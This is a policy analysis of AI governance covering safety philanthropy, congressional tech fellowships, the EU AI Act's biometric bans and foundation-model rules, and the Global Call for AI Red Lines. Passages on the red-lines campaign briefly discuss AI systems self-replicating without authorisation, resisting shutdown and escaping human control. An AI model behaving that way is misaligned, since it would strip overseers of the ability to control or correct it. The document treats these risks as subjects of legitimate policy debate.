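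Few funders clearly support both agendas. MacArthur gave AI Now, a critic of the large AI companies, $2 million for work on national security and AI. Of the American foundations' listed grants, this comes closest to the safety agenda. On the safety side, Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work to reduce the risk of extinction. His stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, as well as liability laws and labelling requirements that could help people harmed by current systems. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, democracy and advanced AI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations, and its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people's control over their data. These examples show overlapping interests,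 but in none of them does a donor pay for both a surveillance ban and a red line on frontier AI.

### Money from the AI companies

Funding may soon grow much faster. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock-market listings, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That projection covers all causes and is four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The fund would be worth $100 billion if the company's value reached $2 trillion, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI already holds a stake in the company worth about $130 billion.

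Some of this money could go to work on present harms. Anthropic says much of its safety research will continue inside the company, and it has named the effect of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund. It has also said the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, so the fund should not directly finance a campaign for either kind of ban. A rights group would still have to decide whether it could take the money and keep criticising the company that gave it.

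Safety groups have a worse problem, because a frontier red line that stopped a company from releasing its next model would probably lower its share price, and so reduce the value of the gifts these groups hope to receive. A ban on social scoring would cost the same donors much less. Money from the AI companies could therefore weaken the campaign for frontier red lines even if none of it left the safety field. Stan makes a related point about research, that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on how highly investors value frontier AI.

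### The fellows in Congress

The best-documented complaint about access concerns a programme that paid for technical staff in Washington. Open Philanthropy supported the programme's first class in 2022. Its Technology Policy Fellowship offered people interested in AI and biotechnology training and full-time placements in government offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit, then took over the work under Remco Zwetsloot, who had run it from the start.

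Zwetsloot explained the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows spend about ten weeks training part-time in how policy is made. They then talk to possible hosts, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. Most fellows received $105,000 a year, and recent graduates received $70,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a congressional office to gain an expert this way without paying a salary.

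In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's chief lieutenants on AI, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped unveil a plan to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

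Critics quoted by Politico alleged that the fellows belonged to a network that was steering Washington towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Many also saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. These charges need different evidence, because fellows serving the companies should have led their offices to favour weak rules, whereas fellows serving the safety agenda should have led them to favour limits on frontier models, which might bind the companies tightly. Support for a licensing scheme would be consistent with either charge, because licensing restricts developers but may also keep out smaller competitors.

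Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions, left the agenda to fellows and their hosts, and refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular policies. He described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off and said some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies. One example he gave of fellows' work, auditing AI tools for equity, belongs to the rights agenda. His reply answers the charge that someone was giving orders, but it addresses the worry about selection less fully, because a donor can shape what an office knows by paying for one sort of expert. Horizon has since said that it does not screen applicants by ideology.

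Loi and colleagues see a direct channel of influence in Heinrich's case. Max Katz joined his office as a fellow in 2022, and Schumer later made Heinrich one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But a senator who already cared about AI would have been more likely both to want a fellow and to be chosen for that leadership role. An office dropping a bill on biometric surveillance after its fellow arrived would be stronger evidence, but neither Loi and colleagues nor Lazzaro's summary gives an example.

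In the later record, a third subject appears, the export of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It describes one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and notes that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another, introduced a bill in August 2025 giving American buyers priority for the best chips. Banks's office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had helped. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the programme a conflict of interest. He also spoke of the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, which is an overstatement because Horizon's largest known donor is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation,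 although some fellows had worked for AI companies. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a directory entry based on tax filings, shows that the foundation gave $11.8 million of the $30.1 million Horizon received between 2022 and 2024. Another $14 million came through two institutions that manage giving for other people, so the original donors are hard to identify.

Besides working through fellows, the safety field approached lawmakers directly. Matsakis reported in the same month as Politico that several new think tanks were pressing for limits on advanced models or on chip exports. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch, and the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. These were small operations compared with the technology industry. Horizon spent $2.66 million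 in its first year as an independent body, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

The number of fellowships in Congress is not fixed either. The 1970 law is open to nonprofits generally, so a foundation that wants more attention to discrimination could fund its own fellows. But senators have limited time, and an adviser who works in the office is more likely to get it than a campaigner who has to ask for a meeting. The rights groups' complaint about access is therefore plausible but unproven, while the evidence mostly contradicts their complaint about grants.

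The programme survived the controversy, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 and a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. But connections to effective altruism have become a liability with the present administration. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that opponents of regulation use such attacks to discredit wider concern about AI, and that some people fear this could break up an emerging agreement on AI rules. A rights group that needs Republican votes for a surveillance ban now has a reason to avoid safety donors, even if it does not object to their priorities.

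## The EU AI Act negotiations: biometric bans and foundation-model rules

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI and imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models. Negotiators argued over both for months before settling them in the same three days of December 2023, so these talks are an obvious place to look for concessions on one agenda made in exchange for concessions on the other.

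A law like the AI Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. Each adopts its own version of the European Commission's proposal. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on one text. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, calls these sessions "secretive". Outsiders know about them mainly from internal Council papers, leaked drafts and negotiators' remarks to journalists.

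### Opening positions

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have stopped police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people from their faces or other bodily traits as they pass a camera. It made exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing imminent threats to life and pursuing suspects in 32 kinds of crime. In December 2022 the governments asked for wider exceptions. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted instead to ban the practice for everyone, not only the police, with no exceptions. It also wanted to ban most biometric searches of recorded video, predictive policing, the scraping of faces from the internet, and several uses of software that infers emotions or sensitive traits.

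Spain, which chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, set out these differences on 17 October in a note to the other governments' ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Several notes it sent them that autumn have the same title.

The rules on foundation models, which the law now calls general-purpose AI models, were added late; the Commission had proposed none. In December 2022 the Council added an article on general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Parliament, voting half a year after the release of ChatGPT, wanted to regulate the underlying models before anyone built them into a product. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, credited Stanford University researchers with helping Parliament see why it should "go to the source of the problem" (interviewed in Hendrix, 2023,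 *Europe Advances Its AI Act*).

In its October note, Spain justified the model rules with concerns from both camps. It said the most capable models might pose systemic risks, such as danger to life or public health and damage to democracy through mass disinformation.

### The November breakdown

Spain prepared separate compromises on foundation models and policing for the trilogue of 24 October. Every developer of a foundation model would have to document it, and developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess risks and let approved outsiders try to make the model misbehave. On policing, Parliament would drop some of its new bans, and those uses would instead be classed as "high-risk", making them legal but subject to requirements such as risk management. In return, the governments would accept more oversight and narrower exceptions for live biometric identification, covering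 16 kinds of crime instead of 32.

The meeting ended without agreement on either subject. But according to Tech Policy Press's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, a tiered system for models seemed within reach, with the stricter duties falling mainly on leading developers outside Europe.

France and Germany then asked for the approach to foundation models to be withdrawn. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting together on 10 November because Spain no longer had a clear mandate from the governments. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative Axel Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that on leaving the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

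By 19 November, Italy had joined France and Germany in a paper proposing codes of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. A Parliament official called this "a declaration of war", according to a Euractiv report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023). The three governments feared that binding rules would hold back European developers, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Bertuzzi said Mistral had shaped the French position through a co-founder, a former state secretary with direct access to President Emmanuel Macron.

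Spain kept working on both subjects. The Council of the EU's note of 24 November asked governments how far they could move on the bans, and warned that they had "very limited flexibilities". On 27 November, Spain told Parliament that it would not go beyond codes of conduct for models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Council of the EU's note of 28 November went slightly further, offering legal duties that a developer could meet by following an approved code. The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December.

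### Thirty-seven hours in December

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December. Shortly beforehand, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that safety checks on the most powerful models and safeguards on surveillance were still in dispute (Baccini, 2023, *22 hours not enough*).

Negotiators dealt with foundation models first and reached provisional terms during the night. An official who was present told the journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann that talks on the prohibitions started only at 6am, when everyone was exhausted. At about 1pm on Thursday, after 22 hours, the negotiators adjourned until the next morning. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (2025), for which the three journalists obtained minutes of the ambassadors' meetings, gives the fullest account of what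 each government wanted.

By then the Council had tabled a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List*. The text would have let police use biometric software to sort people by race, religion or political opinion when the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. It would have banned predictive policing only when police opened an investigation into someone solely because of a software prediction. Daniel Leufer of the rights group Access Now called the proposal "an absolute disgrace", according to IAPP (2023).

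Parliament's side was divided. Henning, drawing on Euractiv's reporting, writes that Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian liberal who led the negotiations alongside Benifei, supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed Spain and wanted a successful deal. Benifei opposed the demands, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

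Talks resumed at 9am on Friday and ended with a deal shortly before midnight. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models and that the Council had won on security.

### What the Act contains

Governments and Parliament formally adopted the Act in 2024. Article 5 lists eight prohibited practices. The bans on social scoring, manipulative techniques, and exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability were in the Commission's original proposal and caused little argument. The table compares positions on the other five and on searches of recorded video, which Parliament wanted to restrict in the same article.

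| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Spain's offer, 24 November | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Ban without exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions and safeguards | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Biometric identification from recorded video | Ban unless a court authorises a search linked to a specific crime | High-risk | High-risk, with authorisation for targeted police searches |
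| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Ban, except for approved therapy | Very limited ban | Ban on inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality, with an exemption for some police work |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for databases | Ban | Ban | Ban |
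| Predictive policing | Ban for individuals and groups | Limited ban for individuals | Ban on predicting an individual's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits |

Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Parliament gained something here, since the Council's December text had allowed 48 hours and listed 19 kinds of crime. Computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods came off the list.

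The largest gap is the exclusion for national security. In November 2022, according to minutes obtained by Maggiore and colleagues, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence must stay "at all costs", and eight other governments later supported the French position. The adopted Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor uses them. The equivalent clause in the Council's December text mentioned only military and defence purposes, though another sentence reserved national security to the governments.

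Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now monitor a political protest by invoking national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer they interviewed, expected the exemptions to have little practical effect, because a use outside the Act may still violate a national constitution or other laws on fundamental rights. Those protections help most in countries with strong courts, and only after someone discovers the surveillance and sues.

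Moving a practice from the banned list to the high-risk list also delayed its regulation. The bans took effect in February 2025, but a political agreement in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for biometrics and law enforcement to December 2027, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Spain's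 offer of 28 November had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, with an alternative criterion of at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

None of these duties is a frontier red line, because the Act does not prohibit any capability. Crossing the 10^25 threshold only triggers more obligations, whereas the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above a tenth of that level. The Act's maximum fine is also higher for breaking a ban (€35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher) than for a developer's neglect of its duties for models (€15 million or 3%).

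### Whether negotiators traded one for the other

The result looks like a trade in which Parliament got binding rules for models, over the objections of three large governments, and the governments got their police exceptions. Tudorache had said in November that the disputes over models, law enforcement and governance were "interlinked" and needed solving in parallel. No concession in a trilogue is final until the whole law is agreed, so the Council could still have reopened the model rules on Friday.

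But the documents show trades only within each subject. In its note of 24 November, Spain proposed keeping an emergency procedure that let police use a high-risk system before it passed the required checks. "In exchange", the Commission would regain some control over such authorisations. Spain also told governments that a duty to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement, and linked it to the bans and police exceptions. Spain offered high-risk status "in the spirit of compromise" for uses that Parliament wanted to ban but governments would not agree to prohibit. Spain was thus willing to put a bargain in writing, but neither this note nor the explanation of the model rules four days later makes concessions on one subject depend on the other.

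Tudorache's remark has another plausible meaning. The model rules needed a new enforcement body, the AI Office, and Spain suggested in its October note that the same office could help the Commission examine complaints about biometrics. That would connect all three disputes without anyone giving up a ban, and an institution created for advanced models could have helped enforce limits on surveillance.

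The timing of the offers is also hard to reconcile with a trade. On 24 November the governments had not yet accepted binding rules for models, but their offer on the bans was already close to the eventual law. Where the final text differs from that offer, as on authorisation for searches of recorded video, it is usually somewhat closer to Parliament's position. If the governments had accepted the model rules in exchange for concessions on surveillance, they should have received more on surveillance than they were already demanding. The national-security clause is the main exception, and France had been insisting on it for a year before the dispute over models.

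A simpler explanation is that Parliament could exploit governments' disagreements about models, but governments were nearly united about policing. Besides the countries that supported France on national security, Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia criticised wider bans on police uses, and Ireland argued against a complete ban on predictive policing. Spain itself already used predictive policing.

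French behaviour after the deal fits this explanation better than a bargain. France, supported by Germany and Italy, kept objecting to the model rules until the ambassadors unanimously approved the text in early February 2024 (Briganti, 2024, *EU countries reach agreement on AI*). If France had accepted those rules in exchange for its police exceptions, it would have had less reason to reopen them. France may have obtained further concessions on surveillance for its final vote. In January the German liberal Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for her group, complained that the drafted text on biometric recognition no longer matched the December deal on crucial points, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). One such difference is in searches of recorded video, which Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described as limited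 to people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. The adopted Act refers only to "a criminal offence". But no published account connects this change to the French vote on models.

Combining the bans and the model rules in one law may still have weakened Parliament, even without an explicit trade. Before the model rules existed, Parliament would have lost mainly the bans and the high-risk rules if the talks had collapsed. Once it had secured the model rules on Thursday morning, it had more to lose by walking out over face recognition on Friday. The elections due in June 2024 and Hungary's turn in the Council presidency from July made a threat to walk out even weaker. Governments that wanted a law also had more to lose if the talks collapsed, but they could accept the failure of a surveillance ban much more easily than Parliament could. To test this explanation, we would need to know whether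 Parliament would have refused Friday's terms in a law without model rules, and no negotiator has publicly said that it would have.

### Competition for hours

The evidence that foundation models took attention from the bans is stronger than the evidence of a trade, though still mixed. Shortly before the last trilogue, *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn't Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate*, an article on the technology industry lobby CCIA's website Project DISCO, complained that recent talks had "almost exclusively focussed" on foundation models. CCIA was not neutral, since it disliked the model rules, and the same article warned that bans could remove useful services. But its description of November still fits the walkout and the weeks of mediation that followed.

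During the preparations, however, the crisis delayed Spain's compromise on foundation models more than its compromise on the bans, which Spain circulated four days earlier. Parliament and Council also held six technical meetings between the October trilogue and 24 November.

Negotiators had plenty of time for the bans in the final session. If they turned to the bans at 6am on Thursday, about seven hours remained before the adjournment, and Friday's session lasted almost fifteen more. That left up to 22 of the 37 hours for the bans and related security issues, less breaks and other business. The bans did not come up at the start, when people were fresh, but this probably mattered little to the outcome, because Parliament did not accept the Council's text on Thursday and everyone had a night's sleep before the decisive day.

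### Who wanted both, and who wanted neither

Parliament voted for both the biometric bans and the model rules, and its two lead negotiators, Benifei and Tudorache, defended both in November. Benifei said then that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement". Tudorache called foundation models the most difficult issue, and his temporary support for the Council's text in December suggests that he would have given up more on policing than Benifei to get a law. This difference in their priorities is the nearest thing in the record to the choice that rights groups fear.

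Corporate Europe Observatory opposed concessions on both biometric bans and foundation-model rules. It objected to the influence of company profits and "law enforcement priorities" on the Act, and later calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). On this measure, rights groups seeking access in Brussels faced much more competition from companies than from safety groups.

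The two agendas also shared opponents. France opposed both binding rules for foundation models and a strict ban on police surveillance, and CCIA criticised both the bans and the model rules. At a meeting on 15 November, the French delegation warned that companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies. Opponents could thus use an argument about competitiveness against either agenda, which gave the supporters of each a practical reason to cooperate.

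Rights groups judged the bans harshly. European Digital Rights, which had organised the 2021 letter calling for them, objected that the EU was legalising live facial recognition in public for the first time (Fortune, 2023). Amnesty International spoke of "a devastating precedent", according to ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023). When Commissioner Thierry Breton described the result as a full ban with only three exceptions, Access Now replied in *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* that such a ban was "a guidebook" for using the technology. AlgorithmWatch credited Parliament with key safeguards but blamed the governments for leaving people unprotected where they most needed protection. These groups had good reason to denounce a trade with the model rules if they believed one had taken place, but they criticised police powers and the governments that demanded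 them.

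## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The EU had put use bans and rules for advanced models into one law. In September 2025, a group of nonprofits asked governments for a worldwide agreement that could cover both. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced their Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September at a UN eightieth-anniversary meeting in New York. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. CeSIA and the Berkeley centre are safety groups, while The Future Society works on AI governance more widely, and another 20 organisations were partners.

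The Call, which is four short paragraphs long, warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations", among other dangers, and then of losing control over AI systems. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch. By July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

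### Examples of both kinds, but no list

The website gives examples of red lines on "uses" (what people may do with AI) and on "behaviours" (what AI systems can do). These two categories match use bans and frontier red lines fairly closely. The forbidden uses include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, killing people with weapons that no human controls, social scoring and mass surveillance. The forbidden behaviours include self-replicating without human authorisation and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The red lines would also forbid developers to build systems that nobody can shut down immediately.

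The Call's organisers do not endorse any specific red line and say that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. A campaigner against face recognition and a researcher worried about AI self-replication could therefore both sign the Call without accepting each other's bans. It combines the two agendas much more loosely than the EU AI Act does.

Some people in the safety camp disliked the vagueness too. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, the user habryka complained that the central question was what the lines were. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was one of the campaign's two lead organisers, answered that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". He added that the core team was unsure of the wording and that he thought some versions would do more harm than good.

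Habryka also saw no natural threshold on which negotiators would converge. Segerie replied that nuclear and aviation regulators manage with somewhat arbitrary ones, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and that having a threshold matters more than the exact number. Segerie conceded, however, that the negotiations could be painful. The reply is more convincing for power stations, whose failure rates engineers can estimate, than for self-replicating AI, for which nobody has comparable data.

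### Why the Call mentions control and not extinction

The launch post on LessWrong, also titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, drew a complaint that the text never mentions extinction. Segerie said the organisers had hesitated over the word and left it out because it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. He argued that losing "meaningful human control" comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early conversations with signatories had also suggested that policymakers found this phrase more concrete.

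He did not say who would have refused, but the 2023 quarrel makes his account believable. The Call was signed by both the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter that called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. Connected by Data might still have signed a text that mentioned extinction, but that would have meant endorsing the kind of language its allies had spent two years criticising.

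This breadth had a drawback for the safety side. One commenter argued that the most important red line would be on superintelligence, because narrower bans might not restrain a system that surpassed people as people surpass animals. The commenter also worried that leaving superintelligence out would make the subject look unserious. Segerie said that the line on self-improvement was meant to cover the precursors of such a system. The commenter replied that developers already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and asked whether the line would forbid only fully autonomous research. If so, a laboratory could get around the line by having a human approve whatever the AI proposed. The commenter suggested a limit on how well AI agents perform long real-world tasks, such as running a small business.

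Segerie did not reject stronger red lines, and in his replies to habryka he listed some "more aggressive" ones, including a ban on deploying any system that an international panel of experts judges to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. A former prime minister and a digital-rights group seem unlikely to have both signed a call for that ban in 2025.

### Which rights groups signed

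Several rights groups are on the website's list, including Paradigm Initiative, which works on digital rights in Africa; the Manushya Foundation, a human-rights group in Thailand; and the Center for Digital Democracy, an American privacy group. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed as an individual. So did Thibaut Bruttin, the director general of Reporters Without Borders, though his organisation is not listed. Brando Benifei, who had resisted the governments' demands on policing in the AI Act negotiations, also signed.

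Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now, European Digital Rights, AlgorithmWatch and Privacy International are not among the signatory organisations. The reason is unclear from the list. They may not have been invited, and some organisations rarely sign statements they did not help to write. By contrast, about a dozen signatory organisations have AI safety in their names. A few companies also signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

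Rights advocates who supported the Call saw it as a continuation of their own work. Marc Rotenberg, a signatory and the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, gave a talk on it for the engineering association IEEE. The announcement of the talk, *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines*, presents the campaign as a way to "amplify" existing prohibitions and cites UN and UNESCO calls for bans on mass surveillance and social scoring. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, also mentions surveillance alongside pandemics and autonomous weapons.

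### Surveillance as a rule for developers

The design rule against surveillance proposed on the OECD's AI policy site would bring the two kinds of ban closer together. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists surveillance both as a forbidden use and as a forbidden behaviour. Under this rule, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) could not track a neighbour's movements or monitor a public street, even if the user gave security as the reason. It would also have to resist prompts meant to bypass its safeguards. The World Economic Forum (2025) had published a milder version in March, under which an agent must not carry out "improper surveillance" through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request.

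Such a rule puts the duty on the developer instead of the police, so it can be enforced before any abuse occurs. It works best for a general-purpose agent that might watch people while doing another task. It is harder to apply to software sold to police for picking out faces in a crowd, because that software exists to do what the rule forbids, and a strict reading would ban it. The governments that demanded exceptions to the EU's ban on live face recognition would presumably demand them here too, and a developer could serve those exceptions only by building the capability. The law would then depend again on how the police chose to use that capability. The word "improper" in the World Economic Forum's version causes a similar difficulty, because whether a use is improper depends on the user's purpose.

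The campaign has not taken up the idea on its website, where surveillance remains among the uses.

### Six domains without surveillance

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops, in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and twice in Paris. Diplomats, researchers from AI companies and civil-society leaders took part. According to the website, the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

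The London workshop was part of the Athens Roundtable on 4 December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes seven domains from that discussion. It combines manipulation with children's safety, and adds autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The table compares these domains with the campaign's examples in the LessWrong post and on the website ten months later.

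| Subject | Examples, September 2025 | Examples, July 2026 | Six domains | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes, expanded | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
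| Nuclear launch decisions | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| AI posing as a human | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Yes, unchanged | No | Political surveillance |
| Critical infrastructure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Decisions in court | No | No | No | Yes |

In the second version of the examples, the organisers added manipulation and children's safety and expanded the entry on cyberattacks, but left the entry on surveillance unchanged. Surveillance therefore remained part of the campaign, but the work of turning examples into usable rules seems to have focused on other topics.

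The way the six domains were chosen may partly explain why a surveillance ban is missing. If they are the domains that came up at every workshop, a subject could be left out because one workshop didn't raise it, even if nobody argued against it. That would also explain the absence of critical infrastructure, which the Athens participants discussed at length. The website does not publish a separate list for each workshop, so it is impossible to say how many discussed surveillance.

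The workshops were also not very independent of one another. The two lead organisers, Segerie and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, both spoke at the Delhi workshop. Its announcement, AI Safety Connect's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, said the session would look for "areas of convergence across jurisdictions". A search for convergence favours subjects that governments are already comfortable with.

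CeSIA had also set out its criteria in November 2025, before most of the workshops. Its research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, says the campaign should probably focus only on lines concerning "severe international risks" and proposes looking for capabilities that rival states fear. Surveillance fits both criteria poorly, because a government that watches its own residents does most of the harm at home and gives its rivals little to fear.

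But these criteria don't explain the whole list. Child safety stayed on it, even though rival powers don't fear each other on that issue. Surveillance also had more agreement behind it, on paper, than most of the other examples: the website notes that all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against it. The difference may be that hardly any government wants to defend AI-generated images of child abuse, whereas many governments buy surveillance systems and want to keep using them. Governments want autonomous weapons too, but those can be used against other states, and the UN already has a forum for discussing them.

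The Athens participants came close to making this argument. They thought geopolitics limited the reach of red lines based on human rights, particularly in a world that includes non-democratic states with weak enforcement. Segerie's account of a UN Security Council debate in September 2025 also lends the argument some support. He reported that almost all members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines, but the passages he chose to quote were about weapons and human control.

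Some of the concern about surveillance may also have ended up under manipulation. The Athens report lists profiling among the risks of manipulation and describes the mass collection of personal data as an important cause of it. A rule against manipulating voters with their own data would help some of the people whom rights groups want to protect, but it would not stop a camera from identifying everyone at a demonstration.

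### What the Athens Roundtable kept

The Athens report lists four proposed red lines in its human-rights domain. AI should not decide criminal sanctions or other life-altering legal questions. People should be able to contest decisions that AI has influenced. Companies and governments should not be able to justify amassing personal data by citing good intentions. The fourth line would forbid using AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression, including by repurposing public cameras.

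That last line is narrower than a ban on mass surveillance. A police force could scan every face in a station to find a wanted burglar without breaking it, although the system would process the faces of thousands of innocent people. Officers could also run the same system at a protest and say they were looking for the burglar. The ban Parliament voted for in 2023 would have avoided this problem because it forbade live identification in public for any purpose.

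The report also develops the human-rights lines less than some others. Its chapters on loss of control and on biological and similar weapons recommend practical steps, such as requiring compute providers to keep logs or using existing weapons conventions in court. The human-rights chapter proposes red lines but no such steps. Because the proposals were not a consensus, the chapter shows that some participants supported a surveillance ban, but not how many.

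Shorter lists that leave out human rights have since circulated. The Future Society's programme page, *International AI Governance*, names the same six risks as the campaign. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's webinar for members of parliament, *Extreme risks from AI*, refers to the Call and names four areas of concern: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. But not every omission is meaningful. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) leaves human rights out of its summary of the Athens discussion, but it also leaves out loss of control, which the organisers have plainly not abandoned.

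Meanwhile, rights groups kept asking the UN to address gaps in the six domains. Before the UN's July 2026 Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Global Partners Digital (2026) called for enforceable red lines and put mass surveillance first among the harms already emerging.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement that the Call demanded by the end of the year. The campaign's own timetable was more modest, and would only have started treaty talks by then, not produced an enforceable agreement. The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February and that the Global Dialogue in Geneva would summarise a fuller set in July. It then hoped that, by the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them.

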